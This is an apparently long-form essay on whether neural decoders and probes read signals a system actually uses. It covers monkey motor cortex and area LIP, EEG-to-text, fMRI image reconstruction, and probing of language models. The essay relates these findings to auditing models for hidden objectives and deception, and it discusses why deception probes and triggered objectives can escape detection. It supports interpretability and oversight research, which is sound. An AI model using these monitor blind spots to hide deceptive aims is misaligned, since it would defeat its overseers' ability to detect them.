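The decoder could detect a dropped plan even though it never reached the muscles, because similar activity had led to reaches in the training trials. A decoder can therefore find an aim that doesn't affect behaviour in a particular case, as long as that aim affected behaviour often enough in the training data. Because the training labels were only left and right, the decoder could only place a state somewhere between the two, whatever else the monkey might have been preparing.

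### Disputes over cancellation

Lebedev points to a conflict with earlier experiments by Georgopoulos and colleagues, who also combined neurons in a weighted sum in a very similar task. During the wait, their sum pointed toward the coming reach, which is hard to reconcile with activity that cancels out. Georgopoulos's monkeys were free to look at the target, whereas those in the 2014 study had to look at the centre. Gaze and attention both affect neurons in these areas, so some of the null activity may reflect where the monkeys were looking and attending. Lebedev acknowledges that the older result may instead be misleading, because looking at the target throughout could make neural activity during waiting and moving appear more alike than it is.

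Lebedev also warns that regression weights need not match real connections. A neuron can help predict a muscle's activity merely because both receive a common input. Applying weights from one period to another can also mislead, because a regression cannot learn the effects of patterns absent from its data. If preparation uses patterns that do not occur during movement, weights fitted to movement could give an output near zero whether or not those patterns can drive muscles. Something must keep the arm still, but it could be a gate further along the path to the muscles. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* (2013) left open the possibility that inhibitory neurons too rare or small to record easily act as such a gate.

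Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025), in *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, tested cancellation without fitting weights to movements. They recorded 520 Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, while marmosets made rapid eye movements. About once a second, a natural input briefly silences a Purkinje cell's ordinary spikes. They compared eye movements with and without this interruption to find the direction in which each cell's silence pulled the eyes. When two cells fell silent together, the eyes shifted by roughly the sum of their pulls. Across the population, the effects perpendicular to the intended movement cancelled, even though individual cells remained active for movements in every direction.

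This is stronger evidence than a regression because it is based on interruptions that changed behaviour. But it concerns a different brain area and the direction of eye movements, not the preparation of a reach. Each interruption probably silenced several cells at once. The researchers don't know why cells would produce spikes that other cells cancel. They suggest the cancellation might be incomplete if the animals could move their heads and bodies as well as their eyes. Activity that has no effect in one experiment may have effects under conditions the experiment excludes.

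Cancellation seems to fail in another eye-movement system. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied monkeys that smoothly followed moving targets. They fitted weights to predict eye velocity from the activity of 146 neurons in the frontal eye fields, and the weights predicted movements well in separate trials. But when they applied the weights to activity from before the target moved, the predicted eye velocity averaged 2.9 degrees per second, in about the right direction, even though the eyes were still.

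Darlington and Lisberger propose that this activity sets a gain, a number that multiplies the visual motion the monkey sees:

$$\text{eye speed} = \text{gain} \times \text{target motion}.$$

The product of gain and target motion is zero when the target is still, however high the gain. To test this, the researchers moved the target for just 50 milliseconds during the wait. The monkeys' eyes responded more strongly late in the wait, when preparatory activity was higher. They also responded more strongly when the monkeys expected fast targets, averaging 3.02 degrees per second, compared with 2.27 when they expected slow ones. In this case, a decoder fitted to output picked up the preparation and wrongly reported it as movement.

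Cancellation is probably one of several ways the brain keeps preparation from causing movement. The 2014 result remains influential, and *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026) cites it as evidence that the brain can specify a movement in detail while withholding it.

### A model that has not yet acted on its aim

Exact cancellation is less likely at a language model's last step than in a monkey's motor system. A monkey has far more neurons than muscles, which guarantees many null patterns. Llama-3.1-8B has far more outputs than inputs at its last step, because the final activation has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Information that doesn't affect the next token is more likely to be in the activations of earlier tokens, which attention blocks can use much later. In the airline chat, what the model computes when the customer mentions money could have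 almost no effect on the next word and still change the recommendation three sentences later.

The monkey experiments give some reason to hope that a decoder could detect aims of this sort. Training a decoder on text far enough ahead favors learning them, just as training on eventual reaches favored learning plans. The decoder might even report an aim in a conversation where the model never acts on it. But the experiments don't show that language models have such plans, or that a decoder would describe them correctly.

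These studies give much less reason to expect that a decoder could find an objective that becomes active only after an untested trigger. The 2015 decoder was trained on trials that ended in a reach. An auditor who hasn't tested the trigger has no recordings in which it occurs, and looking further ahead in the same recordings would not help. Darlington and Lisberger could expose a silent gain with a brief test input because they knew that the system responds to moving targets, but an auditor usually does not know what a hidden objective responds to.

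## A brain signal that can be decoded but may not be used

Preparatory activity in motor cortex is easy to overlook because it has no immediate effect on the muscles. With area LIP, a region of the parietal lobe that helps direct the eyes, the risk is overestimating its role. Its activity predicts which way a monkey will judge a visual pattern to be moving, and many neuroscientists thought it helped the monkey decide. But when researchers silenced part of LIP in 2016, the monkeys judged the motion about as well as before.

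### The decoder's dictum and its critics

Inferring LIP's role from its predictive power applies the decoder's dictum. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the case for the dictum as an argument about linear classifiers. Like linear probes, these classifiers compute a weighted sum of their inputs, and a single neuron can do roughly the same. So if a linear classifier can decode some information from a brain area, a neuron that receives input from that area could decode it too.

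Ritchie and colleagues object that this shows at most what another neuron could read. Training gives a classifier whatever weights best separate the experimental conditions, so it can use differences that the brain itself doesn't. They call such classifiers "informationally greedy". Their main example comes from fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. In one study, classifiers identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, but with only 65% accuracy from MT, an area specialised for motion. Most neurons in MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would reverse their roles. The classifiers seem to have used a bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how it encodes motion.

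Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, defend decoding as a limited form of evidence. A decoder that succeeds on new recordings shows that the information is present, and if the decoder is linear, it also shows that the information is in a format other neurons could read directly. What else it shows depends on how much the test images differ from the training images. A decoder trained on responses to particular photographs of cats and dogs should work on new responses to the same photographs, even if the responses come from the retina, which does not sort animals into species. Success on photographs of other cats and dogs would be more informative. Even then, Kriegeskorte and Douglas think that decoding only weakly constrains theories of what a brain area computes.

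Neither side treats decodability as proof of use, so the dispute is about how strong the evidence is. If 95% of the signals a brain uses were linearly decodable, and 60% of the signals it doesn't use were too, decoding a signal would raise a 50% probability that the brain uses it to only 61%. Decodability is strong evidence only if unused information is hard to decode, and the V1 result suggests that it often isn't.

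Ritchie and colleagues propose to repair the inference by requiring that the arrangement of brain activity predict behaviour in a way that a psychological model of the task explains. A correlation with behaviour alone would not be enough, because a brain area can carry unused information that correlates with the information the brain uses. A psychological model might predict, for example, that people take longer to classify an object near the boundary between two categories. In two studies they cite, people did respond more slowly when their brain activity was closer to a classifier's boundary.

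This is a higher standard, but LIP arguably meets it. According to a leading model of decision-making, the brain adds up evidence for each option over time. While a monkey watches a moving pattern, the average firing rate of LIP neurons ramps up or down, more steeply when the motion is stronger.

### Silencing MT and LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested whether monkeys need this activity. Two monkeys kept their eyes on a central point while a patterned patch drifted mostly one way or the other for about a second. They then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets.

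The researchers first measured how well individual neurons predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was identical. Choice probability is the chance that a neuron's response on a random trial with one choice exceeds its response on a random trial with the other, so 0.5 means no relation. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. The comparison somewhat favours LIP, because they counted MT's spikes during the motion and LIP's just before the eye movement, when the monkey had usually seen all the evidence.

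They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area or the other, and confirmed with electrodes that nearby neurons had gone quiet. To describe the monkeys' judgments, they fitted the curve

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}},$$

where $P$ is the probability of choosing a given target, $x$ is the strength of motion toward it, $\beta$ is the monkey's sensitivity to motion and $\alpha$ is its bias. The last column of the table applies the measured change in $\beta$ to an unbiased monkey that normally gets 90% of trials right at some motion strength.

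| Area silenced | Average choice probability | Sessions | Change in sensitivity | 90% correct becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | −68.5% | 67% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | −3.7% | 89% |

The change for LIP was not statistically significant, and bias did not change measurably either. The monkeys apparently did not need LIP to make the choice, even though its neurons predicted the choice better than the other area's did.

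The drug did affect behaviour in another task, in which the monkeys freely chose between two remembered targets. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain reduced choices of targets on the opposite side by about 9%, consistent with each side of the brain mainly handling the opposite side of visual space. This rules out the explanation that the main result occurred because the injections had done nothing.

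The study found no measurable effect, but its reported statistics don't rule out a loss of sensitivity of up to roughly 9%. That is far smaller than the effect of silencing MT, though silencing an area with a minor role in the decision might cause a loss of this size.

### Two replies

In their main experiment, Katz and colleagues put one of the targets in the part of visual space that the silenced LIP neurons served, and the moving pattern elsewhere. They noted that nobody had yet silenced LIP with the pattern in the affected region. Zhou and Freedman did so in 2019 and found that this impaired the monkeys' judgments more than silencing LIP with only a target there. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* cites the Freedman group's work as evidence that LIP helps an animal evaluate what it sees, as well as choose where to look. On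 this view, the 2016 experiment by Katz and colleagues mainly tested LIP's role in choosing where to look, rather than its role in evaluating the pattern.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, looked instead at how the effect changes over time. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four became less likely to choose the target on the affected side. In most sessions the bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

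Recordings showed that the silenced neurons stayed quiet throughout. Two monkeys also still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment. Other neurons had most likely taken over LIP's contribution to this particular task, though the study does not identify which ones.

In their 2016 study, Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and across sessions and found none. They needed to check because compensation could hide a real effect in a session average. If a bias shrank steadily to zero over a typical session of 409 trials, its average would be half its initial size. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the 2016 injections missed many relevant neurons, which could then compensate almost at once. Their own injections silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue. They also suggest that the more conspicuous motion in the 2016 study gave the monkeys less reason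 to add up evidence over time.

These replies make it likely that LIP influences some decisions, but they don't show that its ramping activity is the running total on which the monkey relies. Jeurissen and colleagues mainly found a bias against one side, and the effects on sensitivity varied between animals. Making one target seem less valuable could produce a similar bias. Their experiment also couldn't settle the question because LIP on the other side of the brain, which also represents the evidence for both options, was still working.

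A null result is therefore as ambiguous in a brain as in a language model. The brain may have a spare copy of the signal or use the signal only in situations that weren't tested. The intervention may also have missed part of the signal, or other neurons may have taken over. Positive results can be ambiguous too, because silencing one area can disrupt another that depends on it. A signal may also be only partly causal. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice-related signals before and after silencing to separate the causal component from the rest.

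### Amnesic probing

Language models are much easier to intervene on than monkeys' brains. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced an influential test of whether a model uses information that a probe can decode. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's activations, erased the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left of the activations.

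To check for unintended damage, they also erased the same number of random directions. In a second check, they gave the correct labels back and retrained the final step to see whether performance recovered. In the version of the test shown here, BERT could see the word it had to name, and it identified about 94% of words correctly without any erasure.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random erasure |
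|---|---|---|---|
| Word's syntactic role, such as subject | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Broad part of speech, such as noun | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85% | 94% | 94% |

In the bottom row, a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing that information did no harm. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that erasure caused, though six is a small sample. The null result for phrase boundaries is also limited. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use them in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, erasing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by about one percentage point.

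The top row overstates how much BERT relies on syntactic role. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and erasing syntactic role removed 738 of them. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random erasure did even more damage. Two methods that erase more precisely needed to remove only 41 directions. Accuracy then fell to 79% with one and 87% with the other, while removing 41 random directions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use syntactic role, but most of the original drop came from erasing other information along with it.

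Another improvement is to swap information instead of erasing it. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", researchers can edit BERT's activations to encode a plural subject, then check whether BERT rates "lock" as more likely than "locks". *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scored such edits on completeness (how fully they change the target property) and selectivity (how little they disturb other properties), and found a trade-off between the two. Every swapping method tested was more reliable than every erasure method, but no method was reliable in all layers. The scores come from separate probes, so they measure whether another decoder can still find the information, which may differ from whether the model can still use it.

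*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also found a gap between decodable and used information, in small models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode three properties, including how deeply the brackets were nested, but only one mattered to performance: which open bracket had to close next. Part of this difference may come from the method, since the researchers erased directions for the unused properties but blocked an attention link for the used one.

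The effect of an intervention can also depend on which layers researchers change. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could read a conversation partner's expertise from a model's early layers, but changing that information affected the model's replies only when researchers did so past the network's midpoint. A researcher who intervened only in the early layers would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a decodable signal in Google's Gemma model, but pushing the model's activations along the corresponding direction did not reliably change its choices about risk.

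### Compensation without learning

Language models also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer while a model recalled facts, another attention layer had a larger effect on the answer than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair in several models, but called it imperfect and noisy. Self-repair is puzzling at first, because nobody disables a model's layers during training, so the model has no chance to learn to compensate.

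Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that often no component needs to respond to a deletion, because some components already oppose others in the intact model. Suppose one neuron in the airline assistant raises the score for "voucher" by 10, and a later neuron, reacting to the first, lowers it by 4, for a net increase of 6. If an auditor deletes the first neuron, the second no longer lowers the score, so the score falls by only 6. That correctly measures the effect of deletion but understates the first neuron's direct effect of 10.

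The researchers tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Instead of only deleting the main signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from its normal value of 1 to its opposite, −1. If a later component switches on to repair damage, its contribution should stay flat until the signal becomes weak enough. If it was pushing back all along, its contribution should follow a straight line,

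$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. This is good evidence against a hidden repair switch in this task, although the researchers chose components whose weights already linked them to words for truth and falsehood.

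Jeurissen and colleagues could see the monkeys' deficit before compensation set in by looking at the earliest trials. Auditors can't do this with a language model with fixed weights, because any compensation is already present in the first output after the edit. They have to look for it by measuring other components or varying the strength of the edit. When an edit seems to do nothing, they can at least copy Katz and colleagues' control by checking that the edit affects some task where it should.

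### What a deception decoder detects

A decoder that seems to detect deception in a model's activations may only be detecting that deception is the topic. Suppose a model deceives users in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and honestly discusses fraud, bluffing or lies in another 100. A decoder that flags all 101 would catch every case of deception, but only about 1% of the conversations it flags would be deceptive.

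Even when a model really is giving false answers, it may not use everything a decoder reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on a Gemma model that they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many simpler features, of which only a few are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

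When the researchers removed 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the answer, 13% of the answers flipped between true and false. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference between 13% and 6% is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had chosen the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to 12% against 9%. Removing the shared features mostly turned "true" into "false", regardless of which was correct, and did not make the model more honest, so even these features did not amount to an intention to deceive.

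A decoder can also miss a state that matters. In the same rankings, 88 of the 100 features to which the answer was most sensitive were not among the probe's top 100. A decoder can miss such a state because it was applied to the wrong layer or can only read a simpler format. Ritchie and colleagues describe an example from the monkey brain. Recordings from single neurons show that some areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but a classifier given fMRI data from those areas could not tell the faces apart. If a deception decoder detects nothing, an auditor needs to know whether it can detect deception in models known to deceive, and whether their deception resembles the kind that the auditor fears.

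## Decoders that do well without reading the signal

A decoder that takes a weighted sum of a few hundred neurons' activity gets almost all its information from those neurons. Many newer decoders contain a pretrained language model or image generator, which can produce a plausible answer without using the recordings. Such a decoder can score well even when its output doesn't depend on the system being studied.

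### Noise in place of brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have trained models to turn EEG into text, hoping to give people with severe paralysis a way to communicate without surgery. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang et al., 2024) tested a widely used design. One network converts the EEG recorded as a person reads each word into a list of numbers, and BART, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, turns those lists into a sentence. BART can already write English, so a fluent sentence doesn't show that the EEG contributed anything.

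Published scores looked respectable largely because of teacher forcing. A language model normally continues from the words it has already written, but under teacher forcing, researchers give it the correct previous words at every step. This makes sense in training because an early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence. But scoring the model this way gives it most of the answer, and a patient who wants to communicate through EEG can't supply the correct previous words. If the true sentence is "I'd suggest taking the voucher", the model receives "I'd suggest taking the" before it has to produce the last word, even if its own attempt began with "He was".

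Suppose a language model with no brain data guesses the next word correctly 40% of the time when given the correct previous words. Under teacher forcing, which always supplies those words, it would get about 8 words of a 20-word sentence right. If it had to continue from its own words, the chance of getting even the first five right would be $0.4^5$, or about 1%.

Jo and colleagues trained some models on real EEG and others on random numbers, then tested each on both. The EEG came from ZuCo, a public dataset recorded while people read film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and no test sentence appeared in the training data. The table shows BART's BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true sentence.

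| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, but with or without it, noise did as well as EEG. One test sentence, from a film review, called the film neither particularly good nor monstrous. With teacher forcing, the EEG and noise versions produced the same garbled words. Without it, the EEG version wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise version wrote a different invented biography. Such outputs presumably still earn some points because they contain common words such as "the" and "of".

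Testing an EEG-trained decoder on noise shows whether its output depends on its input, while training another decoder on noise shows how high a score is possible with no signal. Without teacher forcing, T5, another language model in the study, scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise after training on EEG. A T5 trained and tested on noise scored 15.54, so any decoding of the EEG added about one point at most.

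These results show only that these models did not extract information about language from these recordings. EEG may still contain it. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the noise test on eight models and again found no statistically significant difference on ZuCo. They attribute much of this failure to the data. EEG from the same person changes from day to day, and ZuCo has no repeated readings of the same sentence from which a model could learn what stays constant.

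They therefore recorded people silently recalling sentences over eight days, with each sentence repeated either 4 or 16 times. Each model now predicted an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, instead of writing text. Its score was the correlation between the predicted and true embeddings. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG and from 0.01 to 0.07 with noise.

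This is some evidence that EEG carries information about silent speech, but I would not rely on it much yet. For all eight models, the noise score listed for the new data matches the one listed for ZuCo to two decimal places, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the researchers had measured both. The test sentences had probably also appeared in training, because participants repeated sentences across sessions and the researchers split the data by session. The models may have learned to tell familiar sentences apart, which is much easier than decoding new ones. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, practical brain-to-text systems still rely on surgically implanted electrodes.

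### Convincing pictures from familiar categories

Systems that reconstruct what people see also seem more capable than they are when the test material is familiar. In these experiments, a person looks at photographs in an fMRI scanner. A translator, often a linear regression, converts the brain activity into features, which are numbers that an AI system uses to describe images. A generator then turns the features into a picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Their developers had tested both on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains up to 30,000 brain responses per person.

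The photographs in that dataset fall into only about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" can describe most of them. The test photographs come from the same clusters as the training photographs, and often resemble particular ones even in layout. The translator therefore only has to identify the cluster, and the generator can then produce a convincing picture.

Shirakawa and colleagues then tried both systems on Deeprecon, a dataset designed to keep training and test categories separate. It has 1,200 training photographs, 50 test photographs and 40 artificial test images, according to *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025). The systems still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less. Even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the systems produced a realistic picture that looked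 quite different. An older method called iCNN gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets, so the Deeprecon recordings did contain the information needed to reconstruct the images.

In another test, they shuffled the values of each voxel, one of the small blocks of tissue that fMRI measures, across the test images. This destroyed any link between the brain data and the pictures. They then copied a step from StableDiffusionReconstruction, which generated five images per photograph and kept the one most like the original. The shuffled data still yielded plausible matches. Brain-Diffuser did not select images this way, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

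To measure the drop on new material, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training data. They checked whether the translator's output for a photograph from the removed cluster was closer to the correct cluster than to any of the other 39. Accuracy fell for every cluster, often to 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing.

The algebra of linear regression helps explain this. The features that a linear translator predicts are always a weighted sum of the features it was trained to produce:

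$$\hat{y} = \sum_i m_i\, y_i,$$

where $y_i$ holds the features of the $i$-th training image and the weights $m_i$ depend on the brain activity. Suppose there are two features and every training image has either (1, 0) or (3, 0). Every prediction is then $(m_1 + 3m_2,\ 0)$, and the second feature stays at zero whatever the person sees. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, adding more samples from the same few clusters did not solve the problem, but adding enough different clusters did. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, so a dataset does not have to include every possible kind of image.

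A common way of scoring reconstructions can hide the failure. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction counts as correct if it is more similar to the true image than to another randomly chosen test image. Suppose the test images fall into $k$ equal categories. A decoder wins with probability $q$ when the other image is from a different category, and has to guess when it is from the same one. Its expected accuracy is

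$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) q.$$

With 40 categories and $q=1$, this is 98.75%, even though the decoder can't tell one giraffe from another.

A realistic reconstruction used to be better evidence of accurate decoding, because wrong ones rarely looked realistic. Suppose 10% of reconstructions match what the person saw, and all of those look realistic. If 1% of the wrong ones also look realistic, a realistic one has a 92% chance of being accurate. If a powerful generator makes 90% of the wrong ones look realistic, that chance falls to 11%.

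*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how little brain data a generator needs. It compressed the roughly 14,000 voxels that Brain-Diffuser uses into 50 numbers, and Brain-Diffuser kept between 75% and 100% of its original score, depending on the metric. A better picture therefore need not come from reading more of the brain. The result doesn't show that the system reads only the category, because 50 numbers can distinguish far more than 40 categories. Mayo and colleagues recommend that developers report how well their systems score on random input.

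### How builders have responded

*Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023) presents evidence that MindEye, another reconstruction system, reads more than the category. MindEye used one person's brain activity to pick out the photograph that person had seen from 982 test images, which included over a dozen zebras. Its top choice was correct 93.2% of the time. If there were 40 equal categories, a decoder that read only the category would guess among about 25 images and be right about 4% of the time.

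Shirakawa and colleagues found an accuracy of nearly 0% on a similar task, but they tested Brain-Diffuser's translator rather than MindEye, and their 8,860 candidates included all the training images. If a translator's output stays close to its training images, it will tend to match one of those. MindEye's test photographs came from familiar categories, so its success doesn't show that it could handle new categories.

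Kim, Park and colleagues tested this on three systems in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026). They removed every image containing a broad category, such as animals, from one person's training data, then tested the decoder on images containing that category. An object detector checked whether the right object, such as a zebra, appeared in the reconstruction. The table gives averages over 12 categories and four people.

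| System | Object found, category in training | Object found, category removed | Pairwise identification, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 91.7%, 82.5% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 93.0%, 83.5% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 95.0%, 91.9% |

Removing the same number of random images that did not contain the category made almost no difference, so the loss was not due to having less data. MindEye2 and Brain-IT did badly even though they had also trained on other people's responses to the missing category. Pairwise identification fell much less than object detection, as expected from the formula above.

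Brain-IT, the newest of the three, kept 63% of its success at reproducing the right object, compared with 22% for the other two. The criticism therefore applies less to the best current system, but it still applies to a meaningful degree. In *Brain-IT*, Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2026) agree that current methods are often unfaithful to what people saw, and report that their system needs one hour of scanning to give results comparable to those of earlier systems with 40 hours. In November 2026, Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* described the reconstructions as having "eerie accuracy".

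Kim and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They used an encoder, a model that predicts brain activity from an image, to generate artificial responses to the missing category. Adding these to the training data raised MindEye2's success at reproducing the right object from 9.6% to 28.8%. In a check on one person, correctly paired images and artificial responses closed 64% of the gap to a decoder trained on real responses, while pairing the same images with responses predicted for other images closed only 12%. So the decoder benefited from learning how activity relates to images, not just from practice at drawing animals. But the artificial data must include the missing category, so the remedy would not help with a category nobody had thought to include.

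All of these results concern pictures that people were looking at. *MIRAGE* (2025) notes that the recent advances do not reliably extend to pictures that people only imagine.

### Probes that memorise

A probe contains no pretrained generator, but with enough training data it can still learn a task on its own. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. "Voucher" is almost always a noun, so a probe that can recognise the word in the activations can memorise that label, even if the model represents nothing about grammar.

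Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a set of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. "Voucher" might always count as a past-tense verb, for example. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define

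$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe's selectivity was $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$ percentage points. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, had a selectivity of $97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better at predicting real parts of speech but 21.6 points better at predicting randomly assigned ones, so its slight advantage may reflect its own capacity and be weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang made the hidden layer much smaller, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on real parts of speech barely changed.

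Selectivity can also change which part of a model seems to encode a property. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which makes memorised labels more useful there. The same kind of probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a network that processed ELMo's word representations with random weights. High accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that the trained network learned anything about grammar from context.

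A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real task, but low selectivity doesn't show that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The activations also contribute, because the probe has to recognise each word from them.

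Researchers can also shuffle labels while preserving one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer. Activations from earlier steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had learned something beyond position.

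### What passing each check shows

A decoder passes the noise check if it does much better on real input than a similar decoder trained and tested on noise. This shows that its success depends on the input. If 90 of 100 test models have a hidden objective, a decoder that always reports one is right 90% of the time, but it would do equally well on noise. When researchers train a decoder on real input and use noise only for testing, the kind of noise matters. The decoder could fail on random numbers simply because they may look unlike any real activation. Real activations from a different example are a better substitute.

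A probe passes the scrambled-label check if it learns the real labels well and the scrambled ones badly. Passing makes it unlikely that the probe succeeded by memorising, and suggests that the activations represent the property in a form that is easy to read. But the real labels may still correlate with something simpler. If the deceptive conversations in the training data are all about money and the honest ones are not, a probe that detects talk of money will pass the check.

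Testing a decoder on cases unlike its training data can expose that kind of shortcut. If the decoder succeeds, it has learned a relationship that holds beyond the answers it was trained to give, at least as far as the new cases differ from the old ones. For hidden objectives, auditors could train a decoder on models with some kinds of objective and test it on models with a different kind. If it fails, they also need to know whether the activations contained the information at all, as iCNN's success showed the brain recordings did.

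A decoder that passes all three checks may still have read something the system doesn't use, or have relied on input recovery.

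## Predictive Concept Decoders, trained on upcoming text

A probe trained on human labels can lower its loss by learning the task itself, as Hewitt and Liang's larger probe may have done. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) removed that incentive in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* by training small decoders to match the subject model's own predictions, right or wrong. Knowledge that the model lacks therefore doesn't help a decoder lower its loss.

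Their tool, the tuned lens, is the simplest ancestor of the Predictive Concept Decoder, which Huang and colleagues introduced in December 2025. Both can start learning from text without labels. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's predictions, while the Predictive Concept Decoder mostly learns to predict human-written text.

### The tuned lens

An older tool, the logit lens, takes the fixed matrix $W$ that turns a model's last activation into token scores and applies it to activations from earlier layers, skipping the remaining layers. This often fails because layers can store the same information in different formats. In two of the models that Belrose and colleagues examined, the logit lens's top-scoring token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

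The tuned lens adds a translation step. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a list of numbers $b_\ell$ that convert the activation to the last layer's format. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens's prediction is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big),$$

and training minimises its distance $D$ from the model's final probabilities. If the airline assistant is going to give "voucher" a probability of 67%, a lens at an earlier layer does best by also saying 67%, even if a person would have written "refund".

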